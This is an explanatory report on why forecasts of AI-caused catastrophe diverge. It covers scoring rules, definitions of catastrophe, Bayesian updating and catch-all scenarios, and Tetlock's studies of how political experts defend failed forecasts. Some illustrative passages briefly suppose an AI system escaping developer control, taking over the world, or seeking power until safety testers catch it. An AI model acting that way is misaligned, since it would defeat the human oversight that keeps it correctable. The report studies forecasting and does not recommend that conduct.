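# Expert disagreement and the choice of scenarios in forecasts of catastrophic AI risk

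## The two questions, and a standard for judging a forecaster

Forecasts of catastrophic AI risk are probabilities that researchers and forecasters give for events such as human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, caused by artificial intelligence (AI). No such event has ever happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to count and must rely on judgement. Their forecasts differ widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the final forecasts of two small groups who debated each other for two months in 2023. The median forecast for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the group that worried about AI and 0.12% in the skeptical group.

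A gap that wide raises two questions about the experts. The first is whether an expert's background theory, the general beliefs about how the world or AI works from which the expert derives a forecast, narrows the futures the expert considers. An expert who believes that greater intelligence always brings greater power will easily picture a machine takeover, while one who believes that large institutions absorb every new technology slowly may never picture one. Either expert's scenario set may leave out something important (a scenario is a described course of events that could lead to a catastrophe or away from it). The second question is whether experts revise their judgements when the evidence goes against them.

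Finding out who was right would not settle either question, because a forecaster can reach a good estimate from too narrow a list of scenarios, and a careful forecaster can be wrong through bad luck.

### Scoring forecasts

In this report, a forecast is a probability for a defined event with a deadline, such as "There is a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100." Someone could in principle check that claim, unlike an opinion such as "AI is getting dangerous."

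Researchers grade a run of forecasts in two main ways. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. Calibration is only part of skill, though. Where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

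The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects the difference. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The person who says 30% every morning scores 0.21 in the long run, while a person who says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one scores 0.01. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting honestly. If a forecaster believes p and announces q, the expected score is p(1−q)² + (1−p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

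All this works for rain but works badly for a rare event that can happen only once, as Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post discusses a contest in which one group gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gave it about 0.4%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity is alive in 2100, the 3% forecast gets a penalty of 0.0009 and the 0.4% forecast gets 0.000016, so both have excellent scores. Survival is only 1.03 times as probable on the lower forecast as on the higher one. A hundred separate dangers of the same kind would distinguish the forecasts much better, since the chance that none of them strikes is about 5% if each has a 3% probability and about 67% if each has a 0.4% probability, but there is only one such danger to observe.

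Even milder AI forecasts have little track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Anyone judging these forecasters now has to look at how they reason and how they revise their forecasts.

### What counts as a catastrophe

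Before comparing two probabilities, a reader has to check that they describe the same event. In this literature they often don't. These are the definitions behind the best-known figures:

- Rosenberg and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years, or the human population stays below 1 million for at least as long. The collapse has to begin before 2100.
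- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked both about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and about extinction, meaning a human population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the body that ran the tournament, have summarised its forecasts on AI.
- The same institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the round of May and June 2026, the bar for a catastrophe is nearly the same: of everyone living when some five-year period begins, more than a tenth must be dead when it closes.
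- AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put it to respondents in three versions, only one of which had a time limit, of 100 years.
- The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), means by existential catastrophe the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and gives his estimates for the period to 2120.
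- MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, sets the bar far lower. More than 1 million deaths would count as catastrophic, and so would more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm as large as the collapse of democratic norms.

Scholars have not agreed on one definition either. According to the review article *Extinction of the human species* (2025), global catastrophic risk has no single precise meaning, while existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the same thing as human extinction. One of her objections rests on the fact that humanity will eventually die out anyway.

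The choice of definition has a large effect on the forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the same people answered both questions, so only the definition differed. The AI domain experts, who work on the subject professionally, gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for AI extinction. The superforecasters, generalists with top accuracy records in earlier short-range tournaments, gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The catastrophe figure was four times the extinction figure for the experts and more than five times for the superforecasters.

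Matching figures can mislead just as easily. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, as giving a chance of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives 10% as the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey. But the survey question had no deadline and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Hubinger's estimate is far more alarming because it is for a narrower outcome in a much shorter time. The MIT experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered, but they counted $100 billion in damage as catastrophic.

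Identical wording would not make all survey results comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's median fell in the 40% to 60% band, whereas the AI researchers' median had been 5%. The medians probably differed mainly because people who choose to attend a talk on AI and extinction are not a random sample of any population. Other differences may also have contributed: the organisers had added a qualification to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

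A definition can also exclude the outcome a forecaster fears. An AI system that took control of the world, left most people alive and ran a growing economy would not meet Rosenberg and colleagues' conditions for an existential catastrophe. For this reason, one participant in the worried group moved some probability from existential catastrophe to "takeover" during the project. This lowered the participant's forecast of existential catastrophe, which looks like growing optimism on paper.

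Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the group medians were 32% and 1%. Sarma and colleagues take a similar view of forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They attribute a good part of the disagreement to differing definitions, but think a substantial part remains among people with similar training who look at the same data.

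### How far evidence should move a forecaster

The gap between 32% and 1% is larger than the gap between 20% and 0.12% in percentage points (31 against about 20), but much smaller as a ratio (32 to 1 against about 167 to 1). Every statement about who changed their mind and by how much depends on the unit in the same way. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a probability should respond to evidence, shows why.

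The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four. Write H for the hypothesis that AI will cause a catastrophe and E for a new piece of evidence. Then:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × [P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

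Suppose both groups agree that some test result is five times as probable in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in a world that is not. The forecaster at 20% has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 5 gives 1.25, a probability of about 56%. The forecaster at 0.12% has odds of about 0.0012. Multiplying by 5 gives about 0.006, a probability of roughly 0.6%.

The first has risen by 36 percentage points and the second by less than half a point, but both have multiplied their odds by five. Forecasting researchers often use the logarithm of the odds because these two changes are equal on that scale. Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the log odds, so a given piece of evidence moves everyone who accepts it by the same distance, wherever they start. For a ratio of 5, that distance is 1.61 in natural logarithms.

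Perfectly rational people can move further apart in percentage points by learning the same thing. The two forecasters were about 20 points apart before the test result and about 55 points apart after it, although they agreed completely about what it meant. The first forecaster's odds, however, were about 208 times the second's both before and after. It would take between three and four independent pieces of evidence as strong as the test result to bring the skeptic up to where the worried forecaster began.

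The statement that "the skeptics did not move" is incomplete without a scale. A fall from 0.12% to 0.06% reflects stronger evidence than a fall from 20% to 15%, even though it is much smaller in percentage points. Log-odds are therefore the better unit for judging whether a person responds to evidence, but percentage points are better for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected losses grow in proportion to the probability.

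### When a short list of scenarios is a fault

A large part of a good theory's purpose is to narrow the set of scenarios, since a theory that permitted every outcome would be useless for forecasting. Physicists, for example, reasonably leave perpetual-motion machines off their list of future energy sources. A theory that concentrates its probability on a few outcomes is also riskier, which is a strength, because the result is strong evidence for the theory if one of them occurs and strong evidence against it if none does.

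A forecaster who relies on a theory to rule out an AI catastrophe can't be surer of that conclusion than of the theory. If someone's theory makes a catastrophe impossible, and they think the chance would be 20% if the theory is wrong, a forecast of 0.12% requires 99.4% confidence in the theory. That might be justified, but it is a lot of confidence in any theory about a technology that does not exist yet. A skeptic who wants to defend 0.12% without it has to argue that the chance would be low on rival theories as well. The worried forecaster also has to justify their confidence in a theory, since a forecast of 20% could come from half-believing one that puts the chance at 40%.

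Narrowing is plainly an error when the listed scenarios are given 100% of the probability. Every unlisted scenario then starts at zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all category of unlisted scenarios.

To illustrate the difference, suppose two forecasters list the same three scenarios: AI progress stalls; progress continues and developers keep control of their systems; or one AI system escapes control and causes a catastrophe. The first forecaster divides all the probability among them. The second reserves 5% for anything not listed and scales the three probabilities down to total 95%. Then power grids and payment systems fail together in several countries because thousands of ordinary AI programs, each doing what its owner asked, have reacted to one another. None of the three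 scenarios made this at all likely.

| Scenario | Before, no catch-all | Before, with catch-all | Chance of the observation | After, no catch-all | After, with catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 50% | 47.5% | 1% | 47.6% | 23.8% |
| Developers keep control | 45% | 42.75% | 1% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| One system escapes control | 5% | 4.75% | 2% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Something else | 0% | 5% | 20% | 0% | 50.1% |

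Each figure in the last two columns is the scenario's earlier probability times the chance of the observation under that scenario, divided by the sum of these products for all the scenarios. The first forecaster has to explain the event using a list that does not fit it, and becomes more worried about a single rogue system, which had nothing to do with what happened. The second concludes that the list is probably missing a scenario.

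If a tenth of the catch-all would end in catastrophe, the first forecaster's total probability of catastrophe goes from 5% to 9.5%, and the second's from 5.25% to about 9.8%. Somebody who collected only the totals would think the two closely agreed, and would miss that one has stopped trusting the list while the other is preparing for the wrong danger.

Philosophers of probability have long recognised a weakness in the catch-all. "Something else" does not describe a specific scenario, so there is no principled way to say how probable an observation would be under it. The 20% in the table is a guess. If it were 2%, the probability of the catch-all would rise only from 5% to about 9%. A catch-all lets a forecaster learn from surprises, but how fast they should learn remains a matter of judgement.

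### Why a failed prediction need not sink a theory

A failed prediction does not by itself show that a theory is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to knowledge in general. A theory almost always needs auxiliary assumptions to yield a prediction, about the instruments, the circumstances and the absence of interference. When the prediction fails, we can deduce that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

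Suppose a researcher believes that AI systems built with current methods tend to seek power, and predicts that safety testers will catch one doing so by a certain date. The prediction also assumes that systems will be capable enough to try by then, and that the tests would detect it. If the testers find nothing by that date, the theory may be wrong, or one of these assumptions may be.

Bayes' rule limits this freedom without removing it. Suppose the researcher starts out 70% sure of the theory and, independently, 50% sure that the auxiliary assumptions are all correct. If the theory and the assumptions are all correct, the testers are certain to find something. Otherwise, they have a 10% chance of reporting it anyway. When they find nothing, confidence in the theory should drop from 70% to about 54%, and confidence in the assumptions from 50% to about 23%. Confidence in the assumptions falls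 more because they were less certain to begin with. Given these starting probabilities, a researcher who blames the tests and stays at 70% has made a mistake in arithmetic, and so has a critic who rejects the theory outright.

A researcher can fairly blame a failed prediction on an assumption they had flagged in advance as weak. If the assumption came under suspicion only after the failure, blaming it may be what students of political forecasting call a belief-system defence, an argument that spares a theory after its forecast has gone wrong.

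By the same reasoning, rapid AI progress should raise a skeptic's estimate of the risk only if that estimate rested on slow progress. A common complaint is that all skeptics should now raise their estimates, because AI has advanced faster than most researchers expected. Portfolio traces how researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the latest one. Suppose two skeptics both put the risk at 1%. One thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance and would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, with no danger otherwise. The other thinks rapid progress is nearly certain and puts the risk at 1% either way. When rapid progress arrives, the first should go to 20%. The second should stay at 1%, because that estimate may well be wrong, but the speed of AI isn't evidence against it.

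Actual forecasters fall somewhere between the two. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in two scenarios. The median was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The typical expert on that panel therefore treats fast progress as evidence of danger.

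The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also raised their estimates when asked in a follow-up survey to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour had arrived by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the domain experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even with this assumption, the superforecasters' median was half the domain experts' median without it. Doubts about the pace of AI therefore explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimate. The comparison is rough because, as Hadshar notes, the follow-up question left "extinction" undefined.

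### What would show bias

Two people can disagree indefinitely without either being biased. They may start from different probabilities, or they may differ about how likely a piece of evidence would be on each hypothesis, and if both apply Bayes' rule correctly, those differences will carry through to their conclusions. A forecaster is biased only if they depart from their own standards of evidence in a predictable direction.

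Persistent disagreement is weak evidence that forecasters are reasoning badly. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their paper on the 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they had begun. They argue that this would be puzzling in Bayesian agents but is less so in people who look for confirmation of what they already believe. That inference holds only if the discussion gave forecasters new arguments or evidence. An argument that a forecaster has already heard and weighed has a likelihood ratio close to 1 the second time, so it should hardly change the forecast.

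To do better, an observer needs a record from before the evidence arrives. It should fix the event and the deadline, and give the probability of catastrophe both if some nearer event happens and if it does not. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and considers an indicator that has a 20% chance of coming true by 2030. The forecaster would go down to 6.2% if it did and up to 29.7% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. They also imply a likelihood ratio of about one fifth, which means the forecaster's odds of catastrophe should be multiplied by about 0.2 if the indicator comes true. If the forecaster then drops only to 22%, an observer who knows nothing about AI can calculate that the odds were multiplied by 0.85 instead.

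One shortfall proves little, because the forecaster may have learned other things in the meantime or found a good reason to read the indicator differently. It would be more telling if many forecasters, in both camps, updated fully on welcome evidence but only partly on unwelcome evidence. Psychologists who study political belief use a related measure. Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, tested how ideology relates to rigid belief in two studies with 6,181 participants, and defined rigidity as updating that follows the evidence less. Such a measure needs a benchmark for how far the evidence should move a person. No neutral benchmark exists for AI catastrophe, and the nearest substitute is what forecasters committed themselves to beforehand.

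Tests of how people update their beliefs cannot detect bias in what they choose to read. Someone who reads only sources they agree with can respond correctly to each one and still end up badly wrong. Detecting this bias requires a record of what people looked for and what they passed over.

Testing whether theory narrows the scenario set requires other measurements. The observer would ask forecasters, without prompting, for their scenarios and the probability of their catch-all, then describe a plausible scenario missing from the list. A forecaster who takes the new scenario's probability out of the catch-all and keeps the total the same had already allowed for it. If the total jumps, the incomplete list had been lowering the estimate without the forecaster noticing. Even then, the theory might not be the cause, because forecasters with different theories also differ in profession, reading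 and friends. Separating these influences would require assigning theories at random and keeping everything else the same, which an experimenter can do with students and an invented problem but not with working AI researchers.

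## Studies of political experts whose forecasts failed

Researchers cannot assign theories at random to working experts, but they can record the experts' predictions and question them again once the outcome is known. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this with specialists in world politics in the 1980s. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls how American liberals and conservatives both misjudged the Soviet Union early in that decade. Liberals feared President Reagan's hard line would drive the Soviet leaders back toward Stalinism, while conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet Union but its system would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, introduced reforms more radical than either camp had expected, yet almost everyone still felt they had been right. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the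 change, while liberals credited the failure of the Soviet economy and thought reform would have come without Reagan.

No observation can settle which explanation is correct, because both depend on how the 1980s would have gone under a different president. Tetlock therefore studied both experts' predictions and their beliefs about what would have happened under different circumstances.

### Which pasts experts think possible

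*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures* (1999) brings together twelve linked studies. In the first two, Tetlock compared experts' political outlooks with their opinions of "what if" claims about history. One claim was that if the Communist Party had removed Stalin around 1930, the Soviet Union would have moved toward a gentler socialism decades earlier. Experts on the left found this more plausible than experts on the right, who tended to think Stalin's terror grew out of the Communist system itself. But when the claim concerned Reagan's part in ending the Cold War, it was conservatives who thought a single leader had made a great difference.

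An expert's ideology predicted which turning points in history the expert would accept as real, so the camps did not simply disagree about whether individuals matter.

Tetlock had already examined the most sensitive of these claims in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly took a different course, and some theories imply that such moments were rare. Balance-of-power theory, for example, holds that states combine against any country that threatens to dominate them. Someone who believes this has a reason to deny that Germany nearly won the First World War, and someone who trusts nuclear deterrence has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in nuclear war. In the first of the paper's two studies, professional observers of world politics tended to reject close calls that threatened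 their preferred theory. The tendency was strongest in those who scored high on a questionnaire about the desire for simple explanations and settled answers.

An expert can dispute a claim that history nearly went differently at several points. One such claim is that the First World War would not have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver had not taken a wrong turn in Sarajevo in June 1914 and stopped near the assassin. An expert could reply that another assassin would have succeeded that day, or that the great powers would have gone to war that summer even if the archduke had survived. The expert could also grant that there would have been peace in 1914 but argue that the war would have come by 1920. This last reply is the hardest to refute because it concerns a long chain of events that nobody observed.

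Theories may narrow the futures that experts consider. An expert who thinks the Cuban crisis could only have ended peacefully will probably give little weight to accidental war in the next crisis. Tetlock, however, supplied the alternative histories and asked experts to judge them, so his results show that theory affects which possibilities experts accept, but not which ones they would have thought of on their own.

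The correlations could also have an innocent explanation, since experts may have adopted their theories because of what they knew about these very events. Tetlock partly addressed this with experiments in his next three studies. He asked experts to imagine that historians had found new documents bearing on their beliefs about the past, such as papers from the Soviet archives, and he varied what the documents revealed. Experts tended to accept a discovery that fitted their view, but were more inclined to question the documents' authenticity or the historians' motives when it did not.

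Because the experimenter chose what each expert read, the direction of the evidence must have caused the difference in scrutiny. That difference can be rational, since someone with good reasons to believe a theory also has good reasons to doubt a document that contradicts it, just as a chemist would doubt a report of lead turning into gold. The double standard becomes an error when it is larger than the earlier evidence justifies, and the experiments had no independent measure of how large a difference that evidence justified.

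### Seven replies to a failed forecast

In the remaining seven studies, Tetlock followed forecasts about real events. In 1988, for instance, he asked specialists whether the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power five years later. Others forecast whether white-minority rule would survive in South Africa, whether Quebec would leave Canada and whether European countries would create a common currency. Tetlock went back to the experts once the outcomes were known. Those who had been at least 80% confident were right only about half the time.

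Few of the experts whose forecasts had failed gave up the theory behind them. Their explanations fell into seven types, which Tetlock called belief-system defences. Some of the examples below are his, and the others illustrate the type:

- The conditions were not met. An economist who had predicted that Russia would prosper if it freed prices and sold off state industry at once could say that the government never carried the programme through.
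- An unexpected shock intervened. An expert who had expected white rule in South Africa to last could say that the collapse of Soviet power changed the government's calculations, and that no theory of South African politics should have had to foresee that.
- The forecast was almost right. Experts who had expected the Communist Party to keep power pointed to August 1991, when hardliners detained Gorbachev for three days. The coup would have succeeded, on this view, if the plotters had been more resolute and more sober.
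- The forecast was wrong only on timing. Tetlock collected two decades of his work in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and its first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, has an example from the Iraq war. When troops failed to find weapons of mass destruction, some supporters of the invasion asked for patience and said that the weapons would turn up.
- Politics is unpredictable. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, notes that experts who began by thinking themselves good forecasters ended up sounding like radical skeptics about forecasting.
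- It was the safer mistake. Other supporters of the Iraq invasion conceded that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal, but said that underestimating it would have been worse.
- An improbable event occurred. An expert who gave an outcome an 80% chance can say that the other 20% has to happen sometimes.

Any of these defences can be true. The first two attribute the failure to an auxiliary assumption, which Duhem showed to be a legitimate response to a failed prediction. The safer-mistake defence differs because it justifies a decision without defending the probability. A government might reasonably prepare for an arsenal that has only a 30% chance of existing, but that doesn't excuse an adviser who said the chance was 95%.

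The experts did not seem willing to accept what the unpredictability defence implies. If nobody can forecast such events, the expert should not have been 80% confident in the first place, and should be less confident about the next forecast too.

Together, the seven defences can protect a theory from almost any outcome. Tetlock calls this outcome-irrelevant learning, because experts draw the same lesson whatever happens. In his 2002 book chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he says that experts in general were prone to overconfidence and to keeping their beliefs after a failed forecast, and that those with a strong preference for simplicity and explanatory closure were more prone to both.

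### When "almost" is a fair answer

Defenders of the experts can point out that some outcomes were close. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by 50.6% to 49.4%. Someone who predicted a vote to leave was wrong, but much less wrong than if only a tenth of voters had supported independence. A scoring rule that records only the outcome gives both errors the same score.

Even for a larger event, evidence about the particular case can make a counterfactual credible. The blog post *Tetlock and Counter-factual History* argues that if Lenin had died in early 1917, his followers would not have overthrown the Kerensky government that autumn. Its reason is that no other party seems to have seriously considered such a coup. An expert can defend this claim without a grand theory of revolutions.

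Errors of timing can also be minor. South Africa held its first election open to all races in April 1994. An expert who predicted in 1989 that majority rule would come by the end of 1993 would have missed by four months, but would have understood the country far better than someone who expected white rule to last another generation.

Tetlock tested whether experts are consistent in accepting claims that something almost happened. If they are responding to the facts of a case, they should accept close calls that undermine their theory as readily as those that protect it. Tetlock made this comparison in two studies in his 1998 paper, subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". In the first, experts rejected close calls that would have undermined their account of the past, and in the second, they accepted close calls that protected their own failed forecasts. The experts who most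 wanted simplicity and closure showed both tendencies most strongly.

Collins reports that many experts asked for leniency because their own forecasts had nearly come true, but almost nobody said that a rival's failed forecast should be excused for the same reason.

This asymmetry is the best evidence of bias in the early studies, since it does not depend on knowing how close the 1991 coup came to succeeding. Individual judgements can still be sound. For example, a deterrence theorist who thinks the Cuban crisis was less dangerous than it looked may have excellent evidence about what Kennedy and Khrushchev were prepared to do. But the reasoning is circular if the theorist dismisses the danger because deterrence works, and then counts the peaceful ending as further proof that deterrence works.

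Timing errors need a different test, because a forecaster who says "not yet" without setting a new deadline can never be proved wrong. Some experts argued that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period and that their forecasts would turn out to be right in the long run. Collins repeats the objection that only a few of them could be right about the long run, because their ideologies differed so much.

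### Experts against simple rules

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock scored a much larger body of forecasts, gathered over almost twenty years. A review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the totals as 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. The experts worked on politics and economics in universities, government and think tanks, and had an average of twelve years' experience.

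A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's economy growing by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more. Experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Each rating counted as a prediction, so there were about a third as many questions as predictions. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

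The experts barely outperformed a rule that gave each of the three outcomes the same probability. About 15% of the events that they said had little or no chance happened. They did no better in their own fields than outside them. Rules that assumed a country's recent course would continue did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did much better still.

Some simple rules were less successful. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, has a table drawn from the book. In it, two rules based on how often each outcome had occurred in the recent past rank below equal guessing. A rule's accuracy evidently depends on which part of the past it uses.

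Tetlock found that experts' experience and political orientation had almost no relation to the accuracy of their forecasts, and that famous experts were slightly less accurate. The strongest predictor was an expert's style of thinking, which he measured with a questionnaire and described in terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog "knows one big thing" and applies it to every subject, while a fox knows many small things, combines ideas from several traditions and distrusts grand theories. In the table on Overcoming Bias, hedgehogs scored slightly worse than they would have by assigning equal probability to every outcome. Foxes did better than hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, so their advantage can't be explained simply by more hedging, which can improve calibration but makes discrimination worse.

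Gardner and Tetlock's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) describes "hedgehog" as their shorthand for the style with the worst predictive record. The questionnaire measured style separately from accuracy, so the poor record was a finding and not part of the definition. Hedgehogs did particularly badly over long periods, according to the Long Now Foundation's 2007 summary of a talk by Tetlock.

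Critics have offered several reasons to judge the experts less harshly. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose argument Collins repeats, points out that the questions were hard and the answers confined to a narrow range. Participants had no chance to reject an absurd forecast, such as a million-percent rise in national income, so giving every answer the same probability looked better than it would in real life. Berkeley undergraduates, whom Tetlock included for comparison, did far worse than the experts. Collins adds that many experts probably answered without much thought, with nothing at stake.

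John Cochrane, an economist, objects that the test measured the wrong skill. According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), he thinks nobody can do well at unconditional forecasts, but hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as how far a large stimulus would change national income. An expert could be hopeless at predicting whether a government will pass a stimulus and still know what effect it would have. The twenty-year record does not rule this out. But conditional forecasts are hard to test, because an observer can score them only when the condition occurs, and the expert may then say that it occurred in the wrong form.

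The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the foxes' average. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Averaging cancels errors that point in opposite directions, and the hedgehogs' errors were large and varied. Combining forecasts from narrow theories that disagree with each other can therefore give good guidance, even though any one of those theories is a poor guide.

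The accuracy results are weaker evidence about whether hedgehogs overlook possibilities, because Tetlock wrote the list of outcomes and the three answers covered everything that could happen. A hedgehog could give the right answer too low a probability but could not leave it out. The book also describes an exercise in which experts worked through more detailed scenarios, which made the foxes less accurate.

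### Betting on a theory in advance

Tetlock used experts' own probabilities to work out how far they should have changed their minds, so that they could not dismiss the standard as his opinion. Before the outcome was known, he asked each expert for three numbers: their confidence in their own view of the forces at work, the probability of the event if that view was right, and its probability if a rival view was right. He called this a reputational bet. Afterwards, he used Bayes' rule to calculate from these numbers how confident the expert should now be in their original view.

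Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory, and says that a government has an 80% chance of falling if the theory is true and a 30% chance if a rival theory is true. The government survives. Survival had a 20% chance under the expert's theory and 70% under the rival, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The expert's odds on the theory should drop from 2.33 to 0.67, which lowers confidence in it from 70% to 40%.

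Tetlock found that surprised foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and surprised hedgehogs about 19%. Moving by these proportions in the example, a fox would end at about 52% and a hedgehog at about 64%. Measured in log-odds, the fox would move about 60% of the way and the hedgehog 21%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction and became more confident after losing.

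Under this method, an expert cannot defend a failed forecast by saying that an improbable event occurred. The claim is correct, but the calculation already allows for it, since it uses the expert's own 20% chance of being surprised. Confidence drops to 40% rather than zero because the theory made survival unlikely but not impossible.

It works less well when an expert says that the stated likelihoods were careless. If the expert decides in hindsight that the government had a 65% chance of falling on the theory and a 50% chance on the rival view, the required confidence is 62%, close to the hedgehog's final figure. People do make careless estimates, and correcting them is reasonable. But honest corrections should sometimes make the failure look worse for the theory, and an expert who revises the likelihoods only after the forecast fails can choose the numbers that damage the theory least.

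Collins reports that many experts remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had at the time, and that hedgehogs did this more than foxes. An expert who misremembers in this way is less surprised by the outcome and so has less reason to revise their views.

The 19% figure alone does not prove bias, since hedgehogs may have been just as slow to revise after good news. Moving in the wrong direction after a loss and the one-sided use of "almost" in the 1998 studies are harder to explain as slowness.

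Tetlock also found that experts' forecasts almost always matched what they expected if their own understanding was correct. The expert in the example should forecast a 65% chance that the government falls (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30), because the 80% chance applies only if the theory is right. Very few experts made this adjustment for the rival view on their own. They could say how likely an event would be on a rival view when Tetlock asked them, but they seldom used the answer, which is the most direct evidence in the book that a theory narrows a forecast.

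Tetlock could not assign styles at random, so these findings don't establish that a hedgehog's style causes the errors, and adopting a fox's style might not improve a hedgehog's forecasts. Part of the cause may be an expert's audience. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that reviewed the book, notes that the media prefer decisive hedgehogs, and an expert who has defended a theory on television has more to lose by abandoning it.

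### Small revisions and distant deadlines

Later data recorded revisions as forecasters made them. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. Participants could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed. The most accurate forecasters made many small changes. The weaker ones tended to re-enter their first estimate, or to leave it alone for a long time and then make a big change.

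This is compatible with Tetlock's finding that experts moved too little, because the situations differ. An expert who loses a reputational bet has just received one strong piece of evidence, so a small change is a mistake. A tournament forecaster who follows the news receives many weak pieces, most of which justify only a small change. Repeatedly re-entering the same number is closer to what the hedgehogs did.

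Small revisions may also be a sign of skill more than a source of it. Atanasov and colleagues found that the people who made small revisions owed their advantage to better initial forecasts. A person who starts near the right answer needs only small revisions, and telling a poor forecaster to make smaller ones could worsen their forecasts. Frequent updaters, by contrast, looked up more information and improved over time.

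In the tournament's one randomised comparison, the organisers trained some participants in probabilistic reasoning and gave others no training. Training improved accuracy, and the researchers traced part of the gain to smaller revisions. This is better evidence that good habits can be taught than anything in the 2005 book, but it comes from volunteers answering questions with short deadlines. Few of these volunteers had built a career on a theory that the answers might refute.

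Events decades away are harder to forecast. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. To give the forecasters a reasonable chance, they chose two subjects that change slowly, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to borders. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in short-range forecasts.

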